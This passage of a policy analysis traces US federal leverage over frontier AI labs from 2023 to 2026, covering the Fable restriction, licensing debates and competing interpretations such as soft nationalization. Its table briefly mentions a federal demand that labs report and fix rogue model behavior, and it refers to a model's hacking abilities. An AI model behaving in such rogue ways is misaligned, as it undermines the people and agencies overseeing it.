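| Period | What labs normally had to accept | Strongest federal step |
|---|---|---|
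| October 2023 to January 2025 | A legal duty to answer questions | The 2024 survey |
| January 2025 to May 2026 | Nothing compulsory; tests by consent | The threat of a compulsory order against Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Tests by consent | A license requirement that took two models offline |
| July to December 2026 | Tests by consent, under more pressure | A demand that labs report and fix rogue behavior |

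The middle column shows no steady tightening of state control. Trump ended the compulsory duty in January 2025, and by December 2026 nothing had replaced it. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested going further by licensing AI models, much as new medicines are approved. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted, and the order Trump signed in June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing.

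The right-hand column looks more like an escalation. In the first period, the government's strongest step was a questionnaire. Later it threatened to direct a lab and then took two products off the market. An administration can drop a reporting requirement and still keep power over the labs. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) quotes the scholar Alondra Nelson's view that the administration's approach was "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement", using tools such as trade restrictions and immigration controls.

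When Trump signed the June order, a commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation argued that its voluntary tests were really an involuntary licensing system. Three weeks later, in the Foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the same commentator declared this prediction correct, because the government had by then restricted Fable and asked for limits on a new OpenAI model. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* likewise described an "ad hoc licensing regime". But the Fable restriction rested on export-control law, would have been possible without the June order, and ended after 18 days. A licensing regime would apply to every new model, and nobody has shown that these controls do.

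A weaker ratchet fits better. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued that governments grow during crises and then shrink back, but not all the way. The reporting duty lapsed in 2025, but testing continued. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let federal testers examine their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, and many other leading labs have since done the same. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised federal agencies further access. Each episode left the government with somewhat better access, but all of it still depended on the labs' consent.

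### What did 2026 owe to 2023?

The government's actions in 2023 did not create the legal powers behind the harshest steps of 2026. Officials used export-control, procurement and supply-chain laws and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, all of which were in force before Biden signed his order.

Their motive was also new. The AEI essay quotes the remark that "no one cared about AI until Mythos". That is an exaggeration, but the model's hacking abilities did greatly change the mood in Washington.

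The clearest lasting result of 2023 is the federal body that tests AI models. The Biden administration set it up that year as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gave the federal government staff who knew how to test frontier models and had working relationships with the labs, but it had no power to stop a release.

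The lapse in 2025 may have made the 2026 intervention harsher. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complained that Washington lacked options between those two extremes. Routine reports and an agreed process for handling newly discovered flaws might have provided some. Biden's reporting system would not have included such a process but would have been an obvious place to add one.

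Britain's testing body survived a change of government, and in October 2026 ministers proposed making inspections compulsory. This fits a gradual build-up of state control, but it fits ordinary regulation equally well, because Parliament would grant the new power and the labs would keep their owners and still decide what to build.

### Which interpretations could turn out to be wrong?

| Interpretation | What it implied for 2024 to 2026 | How it did | What would count against it |
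|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Lasting rules; labs decide on releases | Poorly on rules, mostly well on releases | A compulsory order telling a lab what to build or whom to serve |
| Soft nationalization | More levers, and harsher ones after mild ones fail | Mixed | Almost nothing, as written |
| Prelude to a state project | Growing alarm, then talk of a Manhattan Project | Alarm grew, but no merger or crash program followed | No such project by the end of 2028 |
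| Staged escalation | Visibility, then permission, then integration | The triggers did better than the order of the stages | A trigger that clearly occurs without any tightening |

Soft nationalization is the loosest of these forecasts. Its list of levers covers nearly everything a government can do to a company, and it keeps full nationalization as a possible last resort. Cheng and Katzke warned against committing to any one model of the future, which was reasonable in 2024 but leaves little to test. A stricter version would predict that the number of compulsory federal measures aimed at frontier labs rises each year. That prediction would have failed in 2025, when the number fell.

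The Cairo Review's model is nearly as flexible, because any skipped stage can be explained by a "crisis". Its triggers are more useful, since an observer can often tell whether one has occurred without looking at how the government responded. The military's dependence on frontier models is the easiest trigger to track. If that dependence keeps growing and the Pentagon still accepts suppliers' limits or switches suppliers, the model is wrong about what dependence leads to.

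Aschenbrenner's forecast has a date, but it allows for defense contracts, so it could too easily be counted as correct. The Pentagon already had contracts with four AI companies in 2025, and nobody would call those The Project. A fair test would require what made his forecast distinctive, above all a merger of leading labs and a core research team working at a secure site under government control.

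The term "ordinary regulation" can also be applied too broadly. The Fable order counts as regulation under the definitions used here because it was a condition, and Anthropic kept its shareholders and its other products. But a government that can take a product away from all its users with a letter has a kind of power that the 2023 questionnaires did not give it.
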